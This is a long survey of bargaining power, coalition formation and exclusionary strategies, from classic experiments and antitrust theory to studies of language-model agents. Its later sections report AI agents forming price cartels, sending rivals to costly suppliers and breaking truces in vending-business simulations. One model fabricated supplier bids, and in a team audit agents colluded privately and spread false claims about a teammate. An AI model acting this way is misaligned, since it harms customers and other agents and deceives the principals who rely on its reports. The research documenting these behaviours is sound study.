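B depends more on A the more B wants what A can provide, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson left out personal skill because a trait that matters in one relationship may be irrelevant in another.

One of Emerson's examples is about two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. They depend on each other equally and take turns. Then a third child moves in and gets to know A but not B. B wants the same things as before, but A now has someone else to play with. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B, perhaps without either of them understanding why.

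Later theorists turned this into numbers. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016), in *Social Exchange Networks*, review the experiments and describe a theory by Karen Cook and Toshio Yamagishi in which two people settle where they depend on each other equally. If a player's dependence is what it gains over its best alternative, A and B settle where

$$x_A - (\text{A's best alternative}) = x_B - (\text{B's best alternative})$$

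A's best alternative is to trade with C, who is in the same position as B and would pay the same price. The left-hand side is therefore zero. B has no alternative, so $x_B$ must be zero too, and A takes everything, as in the core.

Barry Markovsky, David Willer and Travis Patton proposed a different measure in 1988, the graph-theoretic power index, which depends only on the shape of the network. It counts separate paths leading out from a player, adding a point for each path of odd length and subtracting one for each path of even length. A path of length one leads to a partner, and a path of length two leads to a partner's other partner, who is a rival. A has two partners and no rivals, so it scores 2. B has one partner and one rival, so it scores 0. This was the start of network exchange theory, which later made the risk of exclusion its central idea. People who are likely to be left without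 a deal are more willing to accept bad terms.

All of this depends on A trading with only one partner per round. Suppose A has two items to sell, so that all three players together are worth 2. B then adds 1 even when C is already there, and the buyers no longer compete with each other. The Shapley value becomes 1 for A and 1/2 for each buyer, which splits each sale evenly. A still has two partners and each buyer still has one, but A loses its advantage within each sale because both buyers can now trade.

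Bargaining power can depend on the value of trades as well as the number of partners. Neuhofer and colleagues report that Cook and Emerson (1978) gave everyone the same number of possible partners but, in some networks, made trades with the central person more valuable. In those networks, the central person kept earning more than the others. In networks where all trades had the same value, the differences in earnings shrank to a very low level.

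People also respond when their position changes during the talks. Borch and Girard, in *Predicting Patterns of Exchange in Economic Exchange Networks*, cite earlier research in which the middle person in a row of three got about 23 of the 24 points at stake in each trade. In their own experiments with rows of five, the second and fourth people were strong and averaged 17.5 points when they made the first deal. When the first deal left a row of three, its middle person then averaged 18.8. When it left only a pair, the person who had been strong got just 13.9, because their alternative partner had already made a deal with someone else. The samples were small, but the fall to 13.9 was statistically significant.

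These experiments used binding agreements on a price. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted that people would use their power less when they did each other favours without agreeing on anything in return, and its experiment partly supported the prediction.

### Right shoes and left shoes

Researchers have often studied the A-B-C game in the laboratory. In *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability On Coalition Bargaining*, Murnighan and Roth (1980) presented it to 250 male students as a market for shoes. Player A owned a right shoe and each of the others owned a left shoe. A single shoe was worthless, and a pair sold for 100 points, with nothing added for extra left shoes. Groups of three to seven played at least ten rounds in fixed positions. Members of half the groups could send each other written messages, while the rest could only exchange offers.

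With $n$ players, the Shapley value gives A $100 - 100/n$ points, and the core always gives it 100. A's average payoffs were as follows.

| Players | Without messages | With messages | Shapley value | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.8 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 4 | 80.5 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 100 |
| 6 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 100 |
| 7 | 95.4 | 78.8 | 85.7 | 100 |

The Shapley value predicted results better than the core overall, although it was too low for most groups without messages and too high for most groups with them. The core predicted well only in large groups without messages. Without messages, A needed time to exploit its position, and its average across all group sizes rose from 70.6 points in the first round to 86.8 in the tenth. With messages, its average also started at 70.6 but reached only 73.4. Only 17 of the 500 agreements included everyone.

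In many of the messages, owners of left shoes tried to organise against A. One proposed that everyone ask for an equal split of 20 points each, and added, "It's for our own good!" These attempts rarely produced a deal for the whole group, but A made more cautious demands when the others could talk. Messages had a clear effect across all groups combined, but when each group size was analysed separately, the effect was statistically significant only for groups of seven players. Murnighan and Roth's results support an earlier suggestion that a powerful player can protect its advantage by controlling communication among the weaker ones, which is a form of control over procedure.

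Emerson described such an alliance as one of four ways an unequal relation can become more balanced. In the other three, the weaker side loses interest or finds alternatives, or the stronger side comes to value the relation more, for example because it gains status from it. If B and C agree to deal with A only as a unit, A cannot play them off against each other. An even split between the two sides would give A 0.5, and B and C 0.25 each. But A can privately offer B 0.3 and keep 0.7, which leaves both A and B better off, so the alliance has to be binding or B and C have to trust each other. Neuhofer and colleagues describe an experiment by Cook and Gillmore (1984) in which the weaker players could form a coalition. They did so more often when the inequality was greater, and the coalitions split the profits almost equally with the strong player.

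### When strength invites exclusion

B and C can hold out against A in the A-B-C game, but they can't win without it. In games where the weaker players can win on their own, they may leave a stronger player out because of its strength.

The sociologist Theodore Caplow explored this in 1956 with groups of three people of different strengths. He assumed that a stronger member can control a weaker one, that everyone would rather control others than not, and that allies add their strengths together. Suppose that A has strength 4, B has 3 and C has 2. Any two together are stronger than the third. B would rather ally with C, whom it can control, than with A, who would control it. C is weaker than both, so it has no preference between them. Caplow therefore expected C to ally with either A or B, but not A and B to ally with each other.

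Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested the theory in 1957 with a board game. An experimenter rolled a die, and each player moved forward by the number rolled times their own strength. Two players could agree to combine their strengths and divide the prize. Shelly (1968), in *A Test of a Stochastic Model of Coalition Formation*, reprints how often each alliance formed in 90 games of each kind:

| Strengths | A and B | A and C | B and C | No alliance |
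|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 33 | 17 | 30 | 10 |
| A strongest, B and C equal | 13 | 12 | 64 | 1 |
| A weakest, B and C equal | 24 | 40 | 15 | 11 |
| A has 4, B has 3, C has 2 | 9 | 20 | 59 | 2 |
| A stronger than B and C together | 9 | 13 | 8 | 60 |

With strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players left the strongest one out in 59 of 90 games. When A was the weakest, by contrast, it was in 64 of the 79 alliances. And when A was strong enough to beat the other two together, most groups formed no alliance at all. (The 30 alliances that did form were pointless, and Shelly suggests that the players had got used to forming them, because everyone played all the versions.)

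The 4-3-2 result is odd because the Shapley-Shubik index gives each player the same power, 1/3. Treated as a vote that takes 5 of the 9 points to win, the game is the symmetric majority game again. Harold Kelley and A. J. Arrowood objected in 1960 that the players were seeing differences in power that didn't exist. A's strength of 4 wins the prize only if nobody forms an alliance, which happened in 2 of 90 games.

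An imaginary difference in strength can still affect how much a partner is expected to ask for. Suppose everyone expects allies to divide the prize in proportion to their strengths, as the players' actual deals roughly tended to do. B would then get 3/7 of the prize with A but 3/5 with C, and C would get 2/6 with A but 2/5 with B. B and C would therefore choose each other and leave out A, because they expect it to ask for too much. William Gamson's 1961 theory of the cheapest winning coalition generalises this idea to larger groups.

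Shelly's own experiment raises doubts about this explanation. The rules divided the payoff in proportion to strength in some groups and equally in others. Equal shares removed B and C's financial reason to choose each other. These two weaker players allied in 15 of 20 games with proportional shares and in 11 of 18 with equal shares. The difference was not significant, but with so few games the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Caplow's idea that people avoid stronger partners so as not to be dominated could explain why B and C still often allied when shares were equal.

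Other experiments give mixed evidence on how general the pattern is. David Kline reviewed studies of groups like the 4-3-2 one and found that in some the weaker players united, while in others all three pairs formed equally often and shared equally. He argued that unrelated features of the experiments, such as differences in status between the players, could have produced both results. In a game studied by Ivan Preston, players who allied with the weaker of their two opponents scored higher, but most players chose the stronger one at first, and the competitive players kept doing so. Shelly cites a later experiment by Vinacke and colleagues in which telling players that all pairs were equally good made the three alliances equally common only among those who understood the information best.

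Even real strength can lead others to exclude a player. Suppose four players have 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes, and 4 are needed to win. The largest player needs only one partner, while the other three must all unite to beat it. Its power index is 1/2, and each of the others has 1/6. Theorists call this an apex game, and Oliver's *Selective Incentives in an Apex Game* uses it to study collective action. The weak players can compete to join the strong one, which leaves two of them with nothing, or they can all ally against it and get a third each if they share equally. The strong player's best protection is that any single defector can break up the alliance. In games where players can vote to remove each other, the others may also eliminate a strong rival before it can use its advantage.

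### What a power index leaves out

Shapley and Shubik meant their index as an a priori measure, for questions such as how to design a legislature before anyone knows who will sit in it. Treating every order of joining as equally likely makes sense for that purpose, but less sense for forecasting what particular players will do, because they have preferences about whom to join. Suppose A, with 50 votes, and B, with 49, refuse to work together. C, with one vote, is then A's only possible partner, and A and C need each other. C therefore has as much power as A, and B has none.

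A missing line of communication can have the same effect. In 1977 Roger Myerson adapted the Shapley value to networks by counting only what players can achieve through the links between them. If A and B can exchange messages only through C, the values in the A-B-C game change from 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C to 1/2 each for A and C and nothing for B. The standard index also doesn't account for voters who always vote alike, as agents from a single provider might.

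The calculation does not include skill, so A's index is 2/3 whether it sees that B and C are competing or accepts the first even split it is offered. In Murnighan and Roth's groups of three, A's index was the same in every round, but its average payoff ranged from 50.7 to 72.5 points depending on the round and on whether the others could send messages.

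## Strategies that keep others out

In the games so far, two players left out a third because including it would have left them worse off. An exclusionary strategy instead benefits those who use it by stopping the target from making deals with others. A seller can pay customers not to buy from a rival. Agents can refuse to cooperate with anyone whose code they can't inspect. Members of a ruling group can join forces to remove one of their own. Firms can agree not to trade with somebody, or to stay out of each other's markets. A platform can bar an agent without help from allies. These strategies differ in who bears the burden and in what keeps the participants from backing out.

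### Exclusive contracts

In an exclusive contract, a customer or supplier promises a firm not to deal with its rivals. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) cites several that American judges treated as exclusionary. In one, electricity companies promised Alcoa not to supply rival aluminium makers. The exclusion is "naked" when the contract has no purpose except to keep rivals out.

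Economists of the Chicago School doubted that a seller could profit from contracts that keep rivals out. Suppose a buyer would be 9 better off if a rival entered the market and the price fell to cost. The incumbent, the seller already in the market, earns only 7 from that buyer at the monopoly price. The other 2 is the benefit the buyer loses by purchasing less at the higher price. The incumbent would have to pay the buyer at least 9 to sign, but would gain only 7 from the contract.

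Rasmusen and his co-authors noticed that this argument assumes the entrant can survive on a single customer. Suppose instead that there are three buyers, A, B and C, and that the entrant needs two of them to cover its costs. The incumbent can then keep it out by signing up two buyers, and it earns the monopoly profit on all three. Paying A and B 9 each costs 18 and secures 21. Compared with entry, the payoffs change as follows:

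| What happens | Incumbent | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B sign for 9 each | +3 | 0 | 0 | −9 | −6 |
| All three sign for nothing | +21 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 |

In the first row, C loses 9 and gets no compensation. The incumbent doesn't need C's consent, because the deal with A and B already decides whether the entrant comes in. The entrant itself loses little in this model, since competition would have pushed its profit to zero. With $N$ buyers, $k$ signatures needed, a loss of $x$ per buyer and a monopoly profit of $\pi$ per buyer, the strategy pays whenever

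$$k\,x < N\pi$$

C could stop the deal by paying A to refuse. After paying B, the incumbent has at most 12 left for A, so A would gain at most 3 after subtracting what it loses by signing. C could pay A 4 to refuse and still be 5 better off. The strategy therefore depends on buyers not making side payments to each other.

The incumbent can get the outcome in the second row of the table without paying anyone. If A expects B and C to sign, it expects the entrant to stay out whatever A does, so it loses nothing by signing. B and C can reason the same way. But the opposite expectation can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose the incumbent must offer every buyer the same amount and can't profitably offer more than 7 each. A buyer who signs alone loses 9, because the entrant comes in and serves only the other two. If each buyer expects the others to refuse, all three refuse, and they all prefer this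 outcome to the one where everyone signs.

Rasmusen and his co-authors therefore consider exclusion unlikely when buyers can communicate easily. They add that the incumbent can set short deadlines to prevent buyers from talking. The offer itself may also make buyers pessimistic, since a seller has no reason to make an offer it expects to fail.

The incumbent does even better if it approaches the buyers one at a time and each decision is public. In the example, one can work backwards from the last buyer:

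- If exactly one of A and B has signed, C's signature decides the matter. It is worth 14 to the incumbent, the profit on the two buyers who haven't signed, so the incumbent will pay C 9 for it.
- If A has signed, B knows that refusing would only send the incumbent to C. B signs for nothing.
- If A refuses, the incumbent will still pay B and C 9 each, because 18 is less than 21. A's refusal would change nothing, so A signs for nothing too.

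The incumbent ends up paying nothing because it could afford to pay 18. The same reasoning can work even when the incumbent couldn't afford all the signatures it needs. In the 1991 paper's example, there are 100 buyers, 90 signatures are needed, each buyer loses 14 and the incumbent earns 10 per buyer. Buying 90 signatures would cost 1,260 and bring in only 1,000. But once 70 buyers had signed, the incumbent would pay for the last 20 it needed, so the buyers in between couldn't prevent exclusion by refusing. Buyers can foresee this, so they all sign for nothing. The result requires the incumbent to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. If the decisive buyers could bargain, they could demand most of the monopoly profit.

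Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected parts of this analysis in a comment in 2000. They separated exclusion that relies on buyers failing to coordinate from "divide and conquer", in which the incumbent offers some buyers more than others. Divide and conquer can succeed even when buyers coordinate, if they can't compensate each other. Under standard assumptions about beliefs, it fails when each buyer knows only its own offer, but exclusion that relies on poor coordination can still occur. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) accepted the correction in a reply, but stressed that exclusive contracts are normally unprofitable and exclude rivals only under limited conditions.

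In experiments with people, the way a seller made offers affected how often it excluded rivals. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) found that communication among buyers made exclusion less likely when the seller had to make them identical offers. When buyers could communicate, letting the seller make different offers made exclusion more likely. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) found that sellers who approached buyers one after another excluded rivals significantly more often than sellers who approached them all at once.

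### Cooperating only with agents whose code is readable

Software agents, unlike people, can show each other their code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing an action.

Suppose two agents make a deal that they cannot enforce. Each gets 2 if both honour it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that agent gets 3 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other does. Now suppose both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, honour the deal. Otherwise, break it." Both honour the deal and get 2. An agent that submitted a program with different text would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

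Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs like these can support any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. But the comparison requires an exact match, so a single extra space in one program makes the agents break a deal that both were willing to honour. Two language-model agents would have to run the same model with the same instructions to pass such a test, and agents with different principals will usually have different instructions.

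A more robust approach is to run the other program and see what it does. But if each program runs the other, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that a program should cooperate without looking with some small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise run the other program and respond to the result. With two players, the chain of simulations always ends sooner or later. With $n$ players, each program that looks starts $n-1$ further simulations, and the process is certain to end only if

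$$(n-1)(1-\varepsilon) \le 1$$

With three players, $\varepsilon$ must therefore be at least one half, so each program cooperates blindly at least half of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2024), addresses this problem by showing that Tennenholtz's general result holds for simulation-based programs with any number of players if all the programs have access to the same random numbers. Without them, simulation can't support every outcome on his list.

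The theorems show which outcomes programs can sustain. These usually include outcomes with and without a player the others can't inspect, so the theorems don't imply that agents which can inspect each other will exclude that player. Whether exclusion would benefit them depends on the game.

In the discount game, suppose A can read B's code but not C's. Ordering with B gives A a certain 0.5. Suppose C keeps its word with probability $p$, and A gets nothing if C doesn't. If $p$ is 0.9, A will accept a deal with C that gives it at least 0.56, since $0.9 \times 0.56$ is just over 0.5. C can still keep 0.44, so being unreadable costs it a little money but doesn't shut it out. If $p$ is below 0.5, even the whole discount would not persuade A. Accepting a smaller share doesn't make C's promise more trustworthy either, because an agent that plans to break the deal has no reason to care what share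 it has accepted. C would do better to pay a deposit that it loses if it breaks its word, or to build a record of honest dealing.

Conditional cooperation can exclude an outsider only when the partners can keep the benefits to themselves, and in some games they can't. Suppose each of three agents can pay 1 towards a shared database, and every payment is worth 0.6 to each of the three, whether or not they paid. If A and B can verify each other and both pay, each gains $1.2 - 1 = 0.2$, while C pays nothing and gains 1.2. Being unverifiable is then an advantage, as it was for the firm outside the cartel. A and B could threaten to pay only if C does too, but they would lose their own gains by carrying out the threat.

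### Removing members one at a time

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study groups whose members, unlike the players discussed so far, can still exclude each other after agreeing to exclude someone else. Each member has a certain amount of power, and any coalition with more than half of the group's total can remove everyone else. Those removed never return. The survivors can then remove each other in the same way, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. The final survivors share the resources in proportion to their power, so each wants to survive in a group with as little total power as possible.

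Suppose A, B, C and D have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. Checking which groups would be stable on their own shows who survives.

| Group | Total power | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Any two players | 7 to 15 | The stronger has more than half and removes the weaker |
| D and any two others | 17 to 19 | D has more than half and removes both |
| All four | 22 | A, B and C have 12 between them and can remove D |
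| A, B and C | 12 | Nobody can safely remove anyone |

In the last row, any two of A, B and C have enough power to remove the third. B and C, for example, have 9 of the 12 points and could remove A. But C would then have 5 of the remaining 9 and could remove B, so B refuses to help. For the same reason, A refuses to help B or C remove the other, so the three stay together. D can't break up the alliance by offering one of them a better deal, because D would dominate any group it formed with one or two of them.

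The three weaker players gain because they share what D would otherwise have had, and D loses everything. D's power of 10 is enough to threaten the others but not enough to rule alone. D would have been safer with less power. With a power of 2, the least powerful stable group that could win would be A, B and D, and they would remove C. With a power of 13, D would have more than half of the total and could remove everyone else.

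The alliance depends on the voting rule. If a coalition needed more than two thirds of the power, B and C could still remove A, since they have 9 of 12. Neither could then remove the other, because 5 is less than two thirds of 9. A would therefore lose its place under a rule that looks more protective. A would also lose its place if B and C could make a binding promise to each other. Without such a promise, a minimum winning coalition can be too small for its members to be safe from one another.

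### Refusing to deal and dividing markets

A single firm can refuse to deal with anyone who deals with its rival. Rasmusen and his co-authors give the example of the *Lorain Journal*, a newspaper that refused to print advertisements from businesses that supported a competitor. In a coordinated refusal to deal, or boycott, several firms agree to do this together. If the boycott works, its members gain the target's business or weaken the target's bargaining position. The target loses its partners, and its customers lose a choice.

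A boycott gives every member a reason to cheat, because the fewer partners the target has left, the more it will offer for one. A could lure B or C out of their alliance in the A-B-C game in the same way. Members need a way to detect and punish secret trades, or an enforceable contract.

In a market division, competitors agree on who sells which product or serves which area. Each seller gives up one market and becomes a monopolist in another. No seller needs to lose from this, but buyers pay more because a seller that could have served them has agreed to stay away.

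Like a price-fixing agreement, a market division lasts only if its members value future profits enough. Suppose that $n$ identical sellers agree on a high price and share the profit equally. A seller that charges slightly less gets almost all of the business for one round. If the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, it earns nothing after that. With a discount factor of $\delta$, keeping the agreement is worth more when

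$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\delta} \ge 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The threshold is 1/2 for two sellers and 2/3 for three. If everyone knows when the last round is, cheating in that round carries no penalty. The agreement then fails in every earlier round too, at least among selfish players who can work this out. Dividing a market has a practical advantage over agreeing on prices, because a product on the wrong shelf is easier to spot than a secret discount.

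### Price agreements among language models

Most of the evidence on language models comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. The models can email each other and trade goods. Andon Labs instructs them to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance at the end of the year, so the tests show what models do under pressure to make money, which may differ from what they do by default.

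In February 2026, Andon Labs reported on a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism reports that the price of water rose to $3.00. Accounts differ on how many rivals took part. Claude World, a website that summarises news about the model, mentions all three, but TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions only one rival in connection with the water price.

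The cartel overcharged customers without excluding anyone, but some of the model's other behaviour was closer to exclusion. Futurism reports that the model deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a considerable markup when they were desperate for stock. Economists call the first tactic raising rivals' costs. It can drive a competitor out of a market without any agreement to exclude it, though the reports don't describe any rival being forced to close.

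Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than earlier models. When it declined, its reasoning was usually about the risk of punishment, whereas the reasoning of earlier models that behaved well was often about ethics.

In the five arena runs that Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of its emails that were about coordination was more than twice as high.

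In one run, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. If the plan had worked, Fable 5 would have held A's position in the A-B-C game, with control over whether the competitor could trade at all. As with the expensive suppliers, the plan targeted another seller as well as the customers.

The price agreements were fragile. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its price to $2.14. If customers all go to the cheapest machine, this is the cheating that the formula above describes. Sol would earn 64 cents on every bottle instead of 65 cents on a third of them, or almost three times as much,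 until the others reacted.

Opus 5 also proposed agreements and broke them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) counts 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by the GPT model and one by Kimi. Some of Opus 5's proposals were for price floors. Others would have divided the products among the sellers, so that each agreed to stay out of part of the market. Opus 5 ended with a record average balance of $11,182, but it also made up supplier bids, so the balance doesn't show that making or breaking truces raised its profits.

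In an earlier experiment that looked directly at market division, Ryan Lin and colleagues had language models compete as firms that chose how much of several goods to sell. Their paper, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), reported that the models came to monopolise particular goods without any instruction to collude. A firm's absence from a market doesn't prove that anyone kept it out, because firms with different costs may specialise for ordinary competitive reasons. Here too, the researchers were concerned about harm to buyers, who face a monopolist in each market.

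### Side deals within a team

Agents can also form coalitions when they are supposed to be working toward the same goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits teams of language-model agents for this. The teams scheduled meetings, divided up software tasks or arranged patient transfers between hospitals. In the main test, the researchers gave two team members a private channel and compared the results with runs in which everyone shared one public channel.

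The study measured each agent's regret, which is how much the agent could have improved its own result by acting differently while everyone else's actions stayed the same. A coalition has an advantage when its members have less regret on average than the agents outside it. A second language model scored the agents' messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

The researchers tested 19 models. They told the pair to maximise its joint reward in one condition and gave it no instruction to favour itself in the other.

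| Change compared with the public channel only | No instruction to collude | Instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pairs gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude even without instructions. Their count of 11 is weak support for this. If the private channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more would move up about one time in three. In their example of a message from an uninstructed pair, one agent claims a poster task that suits its skills and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which looks like ordinary teamwork. An extra channel helps any pair coordinate, whether or not it is secret, and they acknowledge that they can't fully separate these effects. The result for instructed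 pairs is much stronger.

In these tests, agents outside the coalition stayed on the team but ended up with worse tasks or results than they could have had. A coalition's success depended on who was in it. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources reached their goals more reliably than coalitions of departments. Persuasion also usually helped the colluders, especially when they presented a poor choice as in another agent's interest. Claims of authority sometimes backfired because the colluders all went for the same task and got in each other's way.

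In a test that came closer to exclusion, several agents in the meeting task repeatedly made the same false claim about one victim, for example that it was away all week. For most network shapes, the rest of the team's belief in the claim rose roughly linearly with the number of agents making it. If the whole team believes an agent is away, they can easily leave it out of a meeting. The overall quality of the schedule changed less than the team's beliefs, so a principal who checked only the total result could miss that its agents had been misled about one member. Checking claims against an independent source significantly reduced the spread of the false claim.

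## How language models bargain in groups

Agents that represent different principals can exclude one of the group openly, without a private channel, by agreeing on a plan that has enough votes to pass without that agent. The proposer has to predict which plans the other agents will accept, and a voter has to notice when a plan would make its own side worse off. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks, mostly in games where a group must agree on one plan.

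### Six parties and one decision-maker

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapted a classroom exercise about a building project. Six parties negotiate over five issues, whose options combine into 720 possible packages. Every party has private scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. One party leads the project and makes the final offer, and another pays for it and holds a veto. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including those two, so it can go ahead even if it falls short of the minimum for any one of the other four.

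The researchers ran most of their tests on OpenAI's GPT-4. When they told every agent to compromise, 81 percent of games ended in a valid deal, but only 33 percent ended in a deal that met all six minimums. In another 48 percent, the deal gave one party less than its minimum, although some possible deals would have satisfied everyone.

The researchers then changed some agents' instructions. They told greedy agents to maximise their own scores while still aiming for a deal. They told a saboteur, which scored higher if there was no deal, to isolate one party by pushing for packages which that party would oppose but others might support.

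| Variant | Games with a valid deal |
|---|---|
| Everyone compromises | 81% |
| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% |
| A greedy project leader | 27% |
| A saboteur that picks its own target | 63% |
| A saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |

Greed did the most damage when the greedy party was the project leader, who sets the agenda. The smaller differences are less certain, because each variant had only 20 runs and a gap of eight points is one or two games. The test was also stricter with a saboteur in the group, because the deal had to satisfy all five other parties. Normally the leader could leave out any one of four parties. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that a party assigned as the saboteur's target scored lower in the final deal, and that the attack worked best when the saboteur's proposals suited the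 leader and the funder.

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, questioned how much the talking mattered. They pointed out that the agents never voted. The software accepted a deal for an agent whenever it met that agent's minimum, so the other five agents could affect the result only by persuading the leader. García and colleagues then removed those five. With GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, a leader that talked to nobody found a valid deal in 80 or 90 percent of games, depending on how many rounds it had to refine its offer. A full group found one in 80 percent. The leader could infer enough about the other parties' preferences from the public description of the game. For example, it could expect an environmental group to oppose permanent damage to wildlife and allow for that without asking.

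This weakens the evidence about sabotage too. If the leader makes little use of the others' messages, a hostile agent can't change much, and García and colleagues found that deals were about as equal with a saboteur as without one. They ran only ten trials per model and didn't test GPT-4, so they could have missed an effect present in the original experiment. Either way, experiments in which agents cannot refuse a deal provide little evidence about how refusals affect who gets left out.

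### One offer and three binding votes

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, gave the agents real votes. Three representatives, A, B and C, each have instructions to get the best payoff for their own group. A separate call to the same language model produces each action. A is the agenda setter and makes the only final offer, and then all three vote. If the offer fails, each group receives its fallback payoff. In one game, A had these plans to choose from:

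| Plan | A's group | B's group | C's group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan B requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| The plan A offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The offer needed all three votes. B publicly asked for the plan that gave A, B and C 51, 58 and 60 points, but A offered the one that gave them 77, 33 and 71. B voted no because the offer would have left its group nine points below its fallback. A and C voted yes, but the offer failed without B's vote, and everyone got the fallback.

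A's offer was a mistake even from a selfish point of view. The other compromise would have paid A's group 57, and both of the other groups would have gained from it. If $p$ is the probability that B accepts a loss, the offer A made is better for A only when

$$77p + 41(1-p) > 57, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{16}{36} \approx 0.44$$

B was instructed to get the best payoff for its group, so there was no reason to expect it to accept a loss nearly half of the time. The plan A offered did have the highest total of the four, 181 points against 169 for the plan B requested. The rules didn't allow groups to transfer points. If they had, A could have given B's group 10 points for its vote and kept 67.

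### Majority rule and unanimity

Ali first compared two voting rules using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In each of the 12 games, the groups' interests conflicted, and exactly one of eight plans made all three better off. A made an opening offer, B and C made counteroffers, and A then made the final offer. Ali ran each game twice under each rule. Before its final offer, A saw the plans that B and C had named, once with their messages and once without. That gave 24 final votes per rule.

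Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group below its fallback, as the theory of majority bargaining predicts. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, and both made every group better off. In the other 22 votes, every group got its fallback. In six control games where one plan suited everyone, that plan passed every time under both rules.

Under unanimity, selfish players who foresee the votes would have done much better than the models did. Only one plan could get three votes from such players, so A should always have offered it. As A, GPT-4.1 offered it in 2 of 24 cases. B and C never proposed it in their 24 counteroffers under this rule.

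Ali then replayed the same negotiations up to the final offer, but added three things to A's prompt: the number of groups that would gain from each plan, a reminder of how many votes A needed, and an instruction to assume that voters support plans that benefit them and oppose plans that harm them. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, A offered the compromise nine times with these additions and once without them. Nobody voted on these offers, but the change suggests that GPT-4.1 could act on a prediction of the votes when the prompt supplied one and rarely made one unprompted.

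### Showing the proposer who gains

That help combined several things, so Ali's final experiment tested one of them alone. Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, played all three roles in 60 new games under unanimity, each with four plans like those in the table. A's favourite plan always made one of the other groups worse off, and in every game that group's representative asked for a plan that benefited everyone. Two copies of A then saw the same request, payoffs and reminder that the offer needed three votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain from each plan.

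A mutual gain passed in 6 of the 60 games without the numbers and in 31 with them. In 26 games only the copy that saw the numbers succeeded, and in one game only the other copy did. Ali's conservative 95 percent interval for the increase is 19 to 59 percentage points. An earlier set of 60 games showed a larger increase, from 1 to 37, but in those games the copy with the numbers also got the reminder about votes, while the other copy got neither.

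Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer picking at random would have offered a mutual gain in about 30 of the 60 games. Qwen's 31 agreements when it had the numbers were therefore about as good as chance. Without the numbers, it did far worse because it kept choosing the plan with the highest payoff for its own group.

Of the 31 successful offers, 17 were the plan that the other side had requested and 14 were the compromise that paid A's group more. A proposer that predicted the votes and then maximised its own payoff would have chosen that compromise every time. Ali notes that a proposer could also succeed by picking any plan marked with a 3, and the near-even split fits that rule.

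People also miss some of the possible gains. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which groups of three people traded coloured chips that each of them valued differently. Without AI help, the groups achieved about 54 percent of the largest possible gain. This game is too different from those the models played for a direct comparison between people and models.

### What a veto protects

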